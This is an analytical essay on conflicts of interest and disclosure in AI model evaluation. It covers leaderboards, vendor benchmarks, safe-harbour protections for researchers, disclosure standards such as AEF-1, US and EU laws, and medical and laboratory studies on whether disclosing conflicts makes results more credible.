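Arena's rules on sampling have become vaguer. The April 30 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explained that new and leading models might appear more often, but the current version leaves this out.

Other changes are real improvements. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. In 2025 it had proposed doing this only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. New votes reduce the effect of luck in the old ones, but the rules do not specify whether the old votes still count. If they do, and luck in 3,000 old votes had raised a score by 11 points, the score would still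 be about 5 points too high after 3,000 new votes.

### Scale AI and private test sets

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops models from learning the answers, but it also makes the questions valuable. Whoever holds them could sell similar questions to a developer as training data, or favour the kind of answer that their own staff teach models to give.

Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards, partly using private questions. Bansal and Maini (2025) note in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also evaluated. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, reportedly without voting rights, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Scale could therefore please its largest outside shareholder and its former chief executive by ranking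 Meta's models favourably. OpenAI and Google reportedly reduced their business with Scale after the deal, which would give Scale less reason to please them.

Bansal and Maini worry that a ranking could be biased even when the company behind it is honest, because the people who write a client's training data may later judge models and may prefer answers that resemble their own. To simulate this, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then asked GPT-4o and Claude to judge the two copies on about 800 questions.

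| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Switching the judge between GPT-4o and Claude moved the result by almost 12 percentage points. The paper reports separate bias scores of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both come from the same gap of 93 votes, so they can't show which judge was more biased. Perhaps the copy trained on Claude's answers was better, and each judge shifted the result about 6 points towards the copy trained on its own answers. Human annotators may also behave differently from AI judges.

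Bansal and Maini saw no such effect in Scale's actual rankings, though they wrote before Meta's investment. They propose that ranking companies publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their ties to developers. A useful statement from Scale would include each ranked developer's share of Scale's revenue and whether the same people write training data and grade the tests. Maini also worked at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, and the paper lists this affiliation.

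### A vendor that tested its rivals

Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, published an unusually detailed disclosure in September 2026. In *IB²*, three Iterate employees tested eleven AI systems, including some from Iterate's competitors, on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and databases (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026). They report that Iterate paid the full $245.99 bill for running the models and accepted no credits, discounts or early access. They did not consult the developers or let them respond before publication.

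An academic who can run a test for a few hundred dollars has little reason to accept a developer's credits. Harder tests of AI agents can cost far more, and running costs don't include the much larger cost of writing the tasks.

The researchers also disclose that leaving Iterate's own products out of the ranking does not remove the conflict. Iterate built the benchmark to check its own systems internally, so the tasks and scoring may suit the way those systems work. The researchers admit that they cannot fix this problem by changing the benchmark's design. They also kept the questions private, and concede that readers therefore cannot check the scores.

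Iterate describes some of its scoring choices in enough detail to show their effect. The lowest-ranked system, which combined two GLM models, lost credit on 23 responses because it wrapped correctly formatted data in ordinary prose. The researchers had set this strict rule before the runs, but another tester could reasonably have used a more lenient program that extracted the data. The choice of hosting company also affected scores, with one open model scoring 26, 62 and 68 through three different hosts. A vendor that wanted to embarrass a rival could have published only the 26. Iterate reported all three scores and used the highest in its ranking because only that host met all of Iterate's technical requirements.

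Iterate did not name that host, whose terms of service prohibit benchmarking. Such a clause gives a company some of the power of a publication veto over people who never signed an evaluation agreement. Readers cannot repeat the test behind the model's published score because they do not know which service to use.

### Account bans and the safe harbour

Independent researchers face greater risks when they test models for dangerous or illegal behaviour. A researcher trying to get past a model's safeguards sends much the same requests as a criminal, and a developer's automated systems may ban both. In September 2024, OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access if they kept asking its o1 model about its hidden reasoning. Around the start of that year, the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, a film artist who was documenting how its model reproduced frames from well-known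 films. Such bans may enforce a sensible rule, but they also let a company cut off someone who is collecting evidence against it.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre (who later co-wrote the Arena paper) and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for this research. Developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. An independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, because a developer that did the vetting itself could approve its friends and reject its critics. Vetting would prevent criminals from simply claiming to be researchers, and banned researchers could appeal.

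Developers have adopted the legal part of the proposal more readily than the part on accounts. Several already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of customer data, and OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But companies have generally kept the right to decide what counts as good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. If companies adopt it, researchers won't have to interpret a different promise from each one.

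A safe harbour would protect researchers who test models already on the market, but it would not give them access before release. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documented such access, so their evidence came too late to affect release decisions.

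## What do laws and standards ask evaluators to disclose?

Most disclosure in AI evaluation is voluntary, as it was when Iterate.ai published its bills and admitted its conflict of interest. The EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York put their duties on developers, and none of them requires an outside evaluator to tell readers who paid it or which shares its staff own. Governments and evaluators have asked for more disclosure in written standards, but nobody can fine an evaluator for ignoring those standards.

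### The Canadian minimum

The broadest guidance comes from Canada's AI safety institute, one of the members of the international network of government institutes. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, addresses developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers alike. It sets out five things that every evaluator should report:

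- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- the method
- the version and settings of the model
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflict of interest

Evaluators should state their relationship with the model's developer or deployer (the company that puts the model to use). ISED argues that this builds trust and helps readers judge how biased a result might be and whether they need another independent test. Helping them decide on further testing is the more practical benefit. For example, a hospital might accept a vendor's own figures on how quickly a model answers, but pay someone else to check how often it invents a diagnosis.

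The post's short paragraph of advice on conflicts doesn't mention sums, shares or past jobs. An evaluator could satisfy it by writing "we have a commercial relationship with the developer", whether the developer had given it $500 of credits or half its income. The summary at the top of the post leaves out conflicts, so an evaluator who worked from it could follow every point without mentioning one.

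The other four items also limit what a biased tester can do. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a rival model gets 87, its lead could easily be luck. A tester who favors the rival can truthfully report 87 against 83, but the claim looks much weaker when the intervals are printed beside the scores.

Earlier guidance from NIST and from the international network covers only automated tests. According to UK AISI, the network completed its document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. ISED describes its proposals as consistent with both but wider in scope.

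ISED wants evaluators to be open by default but to withhold three things: dangerous test material, such as questions about making weapons; working methods for getting past safeguards; and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. How much they withhold depends on the audience. The public can read how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, and perhaps see some invented sample questions. Governments and oversight bodies can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

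The Canadian scheme's exceptions do not cover commercial secrecy, so they would not cover Anthropic's main reason for cutting METR's best evidence in November, which was that it was highly commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other reason, that the evidence could speed up rival developers, might count as a safety concern. Even then, ISED's approach would be to share the evidence with a trusted body. Anthropic refused to do roughly that when a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report.

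ISED suggests that the institutes in its own network receive jailbreak findings and serve as "impartial" keepers of secret test questions. These institutes belong to governments that buy and promote AI, and ISED has an interest in recommending its own network, though the institutes may well be the best candidates.

### AEF-1

The most detailed standard for third-party evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR (2025) reports that its own staff contributed to the standard. Few people outside these organizations knew the work well enough to write the rules, but because evaluators wrote them, there is reason to check whether they are weakest where evaluators would find them hardest to meet.

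AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. It requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This wording covers only control that the developer actually used, so an evaluator could argue that it met the requirement even if the developer owned 30% of it but had never voted its shares. A requirement that the developer "could not exercise" control would have been stricter.

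An evaluator must also publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. For each evaluation, it must disclose relevant conflicts, including payment, equity and current jobs. The equity rules also cover stakes that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator. For jobs, the evaluator must disclose only whether anyone on the evaluation team also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor.

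Evaluators answer these questions in a checklist. A fixed list makes awkward subjects harder to forget and lets readers compare two reports quickly. But an evaluator can answer a narrow question correctly and still leave out what matters most. In November, METR could accurately answer "No" even though one evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic, which METR disclosed separately.

### How a disclosure reads in practice

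Transparency about access and publication is easier to judge from a real report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by stating that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, did fairly light work, and started before METR had employee-like access.

According to a second note, which covers publication, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes to the wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change its conclusions.

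These two short notes cover both what Anthropic could have done and what it did. The lack of redactions alone would not have revealed the veto, and readers who knew only about the veto might have dismissed a review that the company had left almost unchanged. Readers still have to trust METR's description of the changes as minor. METR could have let them check by also publishing the earlier draft, and confidentiality was probably not an obstacle, since Anthropic had asked for no redactions.

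Notes like these are less useful when a lot is missing. Readers of METR's November assessment could see where the gaps were but could not weigh the missing evidence.

Some of the most useful disclosures cover matters that are hard to capture in a yes-or-no checklist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the wish to keep good relations with developers affected the work. METR set a high bar for disputing redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which partly explains why no company comes out worst in the report.

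METR had also offered companies "the silent exit option", apparently a way to drop out without publicity. If so, readers cannot tell whether the companies that stayed were the ones with the least to hide. METR stood by its conclusions but thought future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public are told.

### Three evaluators' own policies

METR judges a tie by whether it would materially reduce a reasonable, fully informed outsider's trust in the assessment. This test spares readers a list of trivial acquaintances and protects the privacy of staff whose ties are harmless.

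The test is hard to apply because METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would see their ties. Someone whose friends all work in AI may see nothing odd in a weekly dinner with an Anthropic researcher, but a member of parliament reading the report might find it odd. The test can also miss ties that matter only in combination. Suppose an evaluator has five ties, each of which would lower an outsider's trust by 5%, and METR treats anything below 10% as immaterial. None would count as material, but together they would lower trust by about 23%.

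Medical journals mostly avoid this problem by asking authors to list every relationship in certain categories. The lists can be long and dull, but they let readers, rather than the person with the conflict, decide which relationships matter.

Transluce's policy, last updated on November 3, 2026, combines the two approaches. Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a scientific question off limits. If a developer pays for an evaluation, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, even when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator. When it reports findings, Transluce also discloses funding from the developer under test, that developer's immediate competitors and the employees of any of these companies. That matters for its current assessment of OpenAI because Anthropic's employees are major donors to Transluce.

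Transluce bars staff from testing a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. The policy does not define "significant", though it does define "direct equity", a term none of its rules use. The US rules for federally funded health research offer one possible definition, which counts income and shares worth more than $5,000 in total if the company is publicly traded, and any shares at all if it is not.

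The automatic bar also applies only to the company whose shares the person holds. A Transluce employee with a large stake in Anthropic could still test OpenAI's models unless Transluce took further steps, as its policy allows.

Apollo Research charges for its work and argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. Its statement *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome and requires staff with a financial interest to step aside. A fixed fee prevents a developer from paying extra for a good result, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Readers can account for that incentive only if each report includes the size of the fee.

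### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in November 2026, people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman read it and published a second, harsher essay on December 3, comparing AEF-1 with the conflict of interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which fits on about a page. AEF-1 is around 19 pages long, and nearly all of its 39 references are about AI.

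Comparing length is unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access to models. It is fairer to criticize the references, because medicine has debated conflicts of interest for decades and the Forum could have used more of its answers.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in the AEF-1 checklist with an invented example. Andy and his sister start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation that his father's charity funds. While Andy is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

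AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and Andy would surely break it by keeping quiet. But that requirement relies on Andy to recognise his own conflict. If he were asked specifically about job offers, he would have to disclose the conflict or lie.

The simplest gap to close is the one on past jobs. AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period, while comparable rules go back between one and four years:

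| Rule | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|
| AEF-1's question on employment | Current jobs only |
| EU draft rules for experts the Commission appoints | 12 months |
| ICMJE disclosure form | 36 months |
| *PNAS* | 48 months |

The choice of period matters in the cases Bak-Coleman cites. Any of the three longer periods would have covered the researcher's move from OpenAI to METR, but the consultant's 2024 work on GPT-4o might fall outside the EU's 12 months.

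The shortage of qualified people is a fair argument against banning former employees, but not against disclosing their past jobs, which would add a few lines to each report and exclude nobody.

AEF-1 also doesn't bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic could control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed Anthropic's equity. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects.

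The cardiologists' rule would suit AI evaluation well. A specialist with shares in Anthropic could help find faults in OpenAI's models while colleagues decided how serious those faults were. The rule would be harder to apply when the whole organisation has a conflict, as may be the case with Goodfire, because it would have no unconflicted colleagues to vote.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 had already gone further. Its conditions on ownership and other business cover a developer's rivals as well as the developer. But the letter applies only to embedded evaluators, and a minority stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably not count as ownership. Anthropic's own criteria are narrower, because they concern equity in the company under evaluation and dependence on it.

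Bak-Coleman's criticism that AEF-1 is too lenient about family interests is less convincing. The standard covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. The US rules for federally funded health research are similar, covering only spouses and dependent children. Few policies would require Andy to list his sister's shares. AEF-1 compares less well on other personal ties. ICMJE tells authors that friendships, rivalries and strongly held beliefs can also be conflicts, even though they are harder to identify than financial interests.

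Future access creates a different kind of conflict, because it affects every outside evaluator that wants to be invited back. A standard could require evaluators to disclose whether the developer had promised further work and on what terms. But readers would learn very little from a disclosure that METR hoped to return to Anthropic, since almost any evaluator with good access hopes to return.

Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors implies a stricter standard than that of medical journals, which require authors to name their funders but not normally to list what those funders own. This often works tolerably in medicine because the funder's link to a company is well known or easy to guess. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, pays for a lot of medical research and controls the drug company of the same name. But nobody could guess from the name of the Survival and Flourishing Fund that its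 main donor had invested in Anthropic. AI evaluators therefore have a stronger reason than medical researchers to disclose their donors' stakes, even if doing so goes beyond normal practice.

Medical journals are also stricter about publication. ICMJE tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. METR's October agreement with Anthropic would have broken that rule because of Anthropic's veto, although Anthropic was not paying for the review. Journals can enforce their rules by rejecting papers, but METR and Transluce publish on their own websites, without review by a journal editor.

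### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes developers evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, but does not itself require outside testers. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test any model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one they have already shown to be safe. They can also skip it if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has so few evaluators. A developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when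 deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, evaluators should be free of the developer's control and should have "appropriate" access, a term the Code doesn't define precisely. Developers pass the evaluators' reports to the EU AI Office as far as confidentiality allows, but the public may see only a summary. The Code doesn't require evaluators to publish their funding or their staff's past jobs. An AI Office workshop on what such evaluators should have to show produced the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's draft regulation of March 2026, which has a 12-month look-back, covers experts the Commission appoints, not evaluators a developer invites.

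California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers its use of third parties to assess them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

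A single sentence naming the evaluators might satisfy that last duty. For example, Anthropic could write that METR had assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release and leave out that most of the evidence came from Anthropic. An early draft of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the original for five years in case the state investigates. This duty applies to the developer's own documents and does not clearly cover a report on METR's website, where Anthropic made some of its most important redactions.

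SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore risk a penalty if it described a paid and heavily edited review as independent proof of safety. The law does not penalize an evaluator for failing to disclose the payment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then revised it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Like SB 53, it regulates developers but does not cover evaluators' finances. Illinois goes further than either by requiring an annual third-party audit, which will make it more important to define which auditors count as independent.

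Journals and some conferences ask academics to disclose conflicts of interest. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to disclose their funding and competing financial interests in the final version of a paper. But many AI evaluations first appear as preprints or blog posts, where authors can decide what to disclose.

Government institutes have public budgets, and their staff must declare financial interests, but most of those declarations go to the employer and do not appear in evaluation reports. The table shows what the public can expect to learn about each kind of evaluation. "Required" means that the law requires publication in at least some of the places discussed here, "customary" means that leading organisations usually disclose the information, and "rare" means that they usually do not.

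| | Developer | Third-party evaluator | Government institute | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Customary | Customary | Required, through public budgets | Customary |
| Who owns shares | Rare | Customary for the evaluator, rare for its donors | Rare | Customary in journals, rare elsewhere |
| Who chose the tests | Customary | Customary | Customary | Customary |
| Who could redact | Rare | Customary | Rare | Rare |
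| Staff ties | Rare | Customary for current jobs, rare for past jobs and friendships | Rare | Customary for current employers, rare for friendships |
| What was withheld | Required in California, in general terms | Customary, in general terms | Rare | Customary for secret test questions |

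## Does disclosing a conflict make a result more credible?

Disclosing a conflict of interest can help readers give a result the weight it deserves and still make them believe it less, because some results deserve little weight. People who ask evaluators to disclose conflicts often hope that this will build trust, but that hope confuses helping readers judge a result with making them believe it. ISED writes that disclosure "can be critical to building trust", but cites no evidence.

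### What a pass is worth

Suppose half of all new models are safe, and evaluators pass or fail each one. An independent evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A conflicted evaluator, reluctant to annoy the developer, passes 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones.

Given 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, the independent evaluator passes 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. A model it passes therefore has an 83% chance of being safe (95 of 115). The conflicted evaluator passes 98 safe models and 60 unsafe ones, so a model it passes has only a 62% chance of being safe. A reader who doesn't know which evaluator ran the test, and considers each equally likely, would put the chance at 71%.

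| What the reader knows about the evaluator | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is unsafe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| It is independent | 83% | 94% |
| It is conflicted | 62% | 95% |
| It could be either | 71% | 94% |

Disclosure raises this reader's trust in the independent evaluator's passes from 71% to 83% and lowers their trust in the conflicted evaluator's passes from 71% to 62%. Averaged over all the passes, the figure stays at 71%. Disclosure therefore can't make a well-informed public more confident in AI tests as a whole. It would raise overall confidence only if people had been too suspicious before, for example because they assumed that every evaluator was conflicted. People who had assumed that every evaluator was independent would become less confident.

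Disclosure helps people who rely on evaluations make better decisions. Suppose a hospital will use a model only if it has at least a 75% chance of being safe. Without disclosure, no pass meets that standard, so the hospital rejects every model. With disclosure, it can accept the models that the independent evaluator passed. A hospital that required only a 65% chance would accept every model that passed if it didn't know which evaluator was conflicted, even though the models passed by the conflicted evaluator have less than a 65% chance of being safe.

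A failing grade from the conflicted evaluator is strong evidence that a model is unsafe. The evaluator fails only 2 of the 100 safe models and 40 of the 100 unsafe ones, so 40 of its 42 failing grades are correct. Its failing grades are slightly more reliable than the independent evaluator's, because an evaluator that is reluctant to fail models does so mostly when the evidence is overwhelming. For the same reason, CAISI's finding that a Chinese model was cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks deserves more trust than its findings in favour of American models.

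A conflicted evaluator's failing grade helps readers only if they see it, and a developer with a publication veto could block it. The conflicted evaluator also misses 60 of the 100 unsafe models, three times as many as the independent one, so the absence of a failing grade is weak evidence that a model is safe. If an evaluator instead benefits from alarming results, its passes are stronger evidence than its failing grades.

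The example is simpler than real life because the reader knows that the conflicted evaluator passes 60% of unsafe models. If it passed only 25% of them, a model it passed would have an 80% chance of being safe. If it passed 90%, the chance would be 52%, barely higher than before the test. A reader who learns only that the evaluator has "a commercial relationship" with the developer cannot tell which of these figures applies. Estimating an evaluator's leniency would take a long record of its past grades and of how the models turned out, and hardly any such record exists for catastrophic risks.

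### Why silence should count against an evaluator

Some economists have argued that disclosure doesn't need to be mandatory, because readers will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Grossman (1981) made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* about sellers who know more than their customers. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result the same year.

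Suppose five evaluators get 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their income from developers, and each wants to look as independent as possible. If none of them discloses its share, readers can only assume the average, 20%. The evaluators at 0% and 10% look less independent than they are, so they disclose. Readers now know that the remaining three average 30%, which gives the one at 20% a reason to disclose too. That leaves an average of 35%, so the one at 30% also discloses. The evaluator at 40% gains nothing by disclosing, but readers can infer its share because it is the only one that hasn't.

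The argument holds only if disclosures are truthful, which usually requires that someone can check them or punish a lie. Disclosing must also take no money or effort. Finally, readers must know that the evaluator has something to disclose, notice when it doesn't disclose it, and draw the right conclusion.

AI evaluation often fails to meet these conditions. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI barred it from revealing who had paid for FrontierMath. Disclosing a friendship or a job offer means giving up some privacy. Most readers also don't know what a complete disclosure would contain, so they won't notice when a report lists current jobs but leaves out past ones. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. A wary buyer would wonder which charts the salesman had left at the office, but would have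 to think of that question unprompted.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If the theory were right, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and every sender with a higher number would reveal it.

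In practice, the senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. On average, the senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, so those with a low number had a good idea of whether withholding it would benefit them.

The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations also get little feedback. Someone who trusts a reassuring report may never learn whether it was too favorable, since most models cause no catastrophe whether or not the evaluator was careful. Even if a problem emerges, few people will go back to check what the evaluator left out of its conflict statement.

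A standard checklist like AEF-1's makes missing disclosures easier to notice because readers can see which questions were left blank, but it helps only with the subjects it asks about.

### How doctors and reviewers use disclosures

Most of the evidence on how expert readers use disclosures comes from medicine. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries came in 27 versions, one for each combination of drug, methodological quality (three levels) and funding disclosure. Each version named either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, as the funder, or did not mention funding.

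The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial. Company funding multiplied the odds that they would be willing by 0.52 compared with NIH funding, and by 0.68 compared with no statement about funding. If half of the doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after the same trial with company funding. Company funding also made the doctors less confident in the results and led them to rate the same methods as less rigorous.

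The researchers worried that doctors had trusted even large, well-designed trials less because of their funding. They thought a trial's methods should matter more to its credibility than who paid for it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. Methods did matter more in their own results, where moving from the weakest design to the strongest multiplied the odds of prescribing by nearly five, a much bigger effect than funding had. It is also reasonable to trust well-designed trials somewhat less because of their funding, since sponsors can influence a drug study in ways that the usual quality checks do not detect.

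The experiment shows that disclosure can make experts believe a result less, but the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary reading. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors knew the trials were not real and that the study was about funding. Doctors who know that researchers are watching for a reaction to company money will probably react more strongly than usual. A later trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave three groups of general practitioners summaries with different amounts of information about funding and conflicts. It found no evidence that this had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions, though a small effect remains possible.

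The most realistic test, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), studied 838 reviewers at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over more than three years. The journal normally keeps authors' conflict statements from its reviewers. For the trial, it sent the statements to about half of them, chosen so that each paper would usually have some reviewers who had seen its statement and some who had not. The reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5, and the editors did not know about the trial.

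| Papers | Average score with the statement | Average score without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 569 without one | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Learning about a conflict did not lower the scores. They rose slightly, though the difference could easily be chance. The journal's editors had previously said it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, and the interval rules out a drop anywhere near that large.

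In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the statements remembered seeing them. Reviewers in general said conflicts were important and strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Yet when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the opposite situation, their answers were almost the same as their real scores. Of the 221 who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected them at all.

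This may be partly a sensible response to mild conflicts, although it looks like a serious failure of disclosure. The journal's form counted grants from governments, charities and universities as well as payments from companies, and few reviewers would mark a paper down for a government grant. On average, the reviewers disagreed that the conflicted papers' authors had significant conflicts. Companies had funded only 115 of the papers, too few to rule out a fall of about a quarter of a point in their ratings. The reviewers could also read the whole paper and judge its methods directly, so they had less need to rely on clues about the authors.

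John and colleagues also point out that reviewers get no guidance on what to do with a disclosure. A reviewer who learns that a company paid for a study could recommend rejection, check the statistics more closely or ask for another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. Readers of AI evaluations also lack such guidance. METR's note that Anthropic could have vetoed its October review is clear and complete, but readers have no way to calculate how much it should change their confidence in the review.

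### How disclosure changes the person who discloses

Disclosure may also change the result itself. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found, in an experiment with 147 students, that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and each gave an estimator a written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the advisers with this conflict had it disclosed in large bold type directly under their suggestion.

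| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

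Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. It also made the estimators more sceptical, but the typical gap between their guess and the suggestion grew by only about $2.50, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less money than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. In moral licensing, they feel less guilty about misleading people who have already been warned.

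The researchers acknowledged a weakness in the coin experiment. The students generally underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and estimators who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer. After disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value, but errors grew because individual guesses were so scattered. The fall in estimators' earnings was only borderline statistically significant.

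A second experiment dealt with most of these problems. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh from detailed information. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,000 if they did not disclose it and $255,000 if they did. The estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which helped their accuracy. But Cain reports that disclosure had much the same effect on earnings as in the coin experiment.

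Sunita Sah, a psychologist who has often worked with Cain and Loewenstein, later found that when advisers disclosed a conflict face to face, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure weakened if someone else made the disclosure or if people could decide in private. In 2018, Sah and colleagues also found that readers who were not thinking hard could take a disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the writer more. This reaction is understandable, since a company is unlikely to pay a consultant who knows nothing about the subject. But a rise in trust after a disclosure may not be evidence that readers understood it.

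Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent it. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosing a conflict made advisers less biased in settings with a strong norm of putting the client first, such as medicine. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments with encouraging results often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain has some stake in defending the original finding, but the point is good, because most conflicted experts probably believe what they say, and advice is harder to discount when the adviser is plainly sincere.

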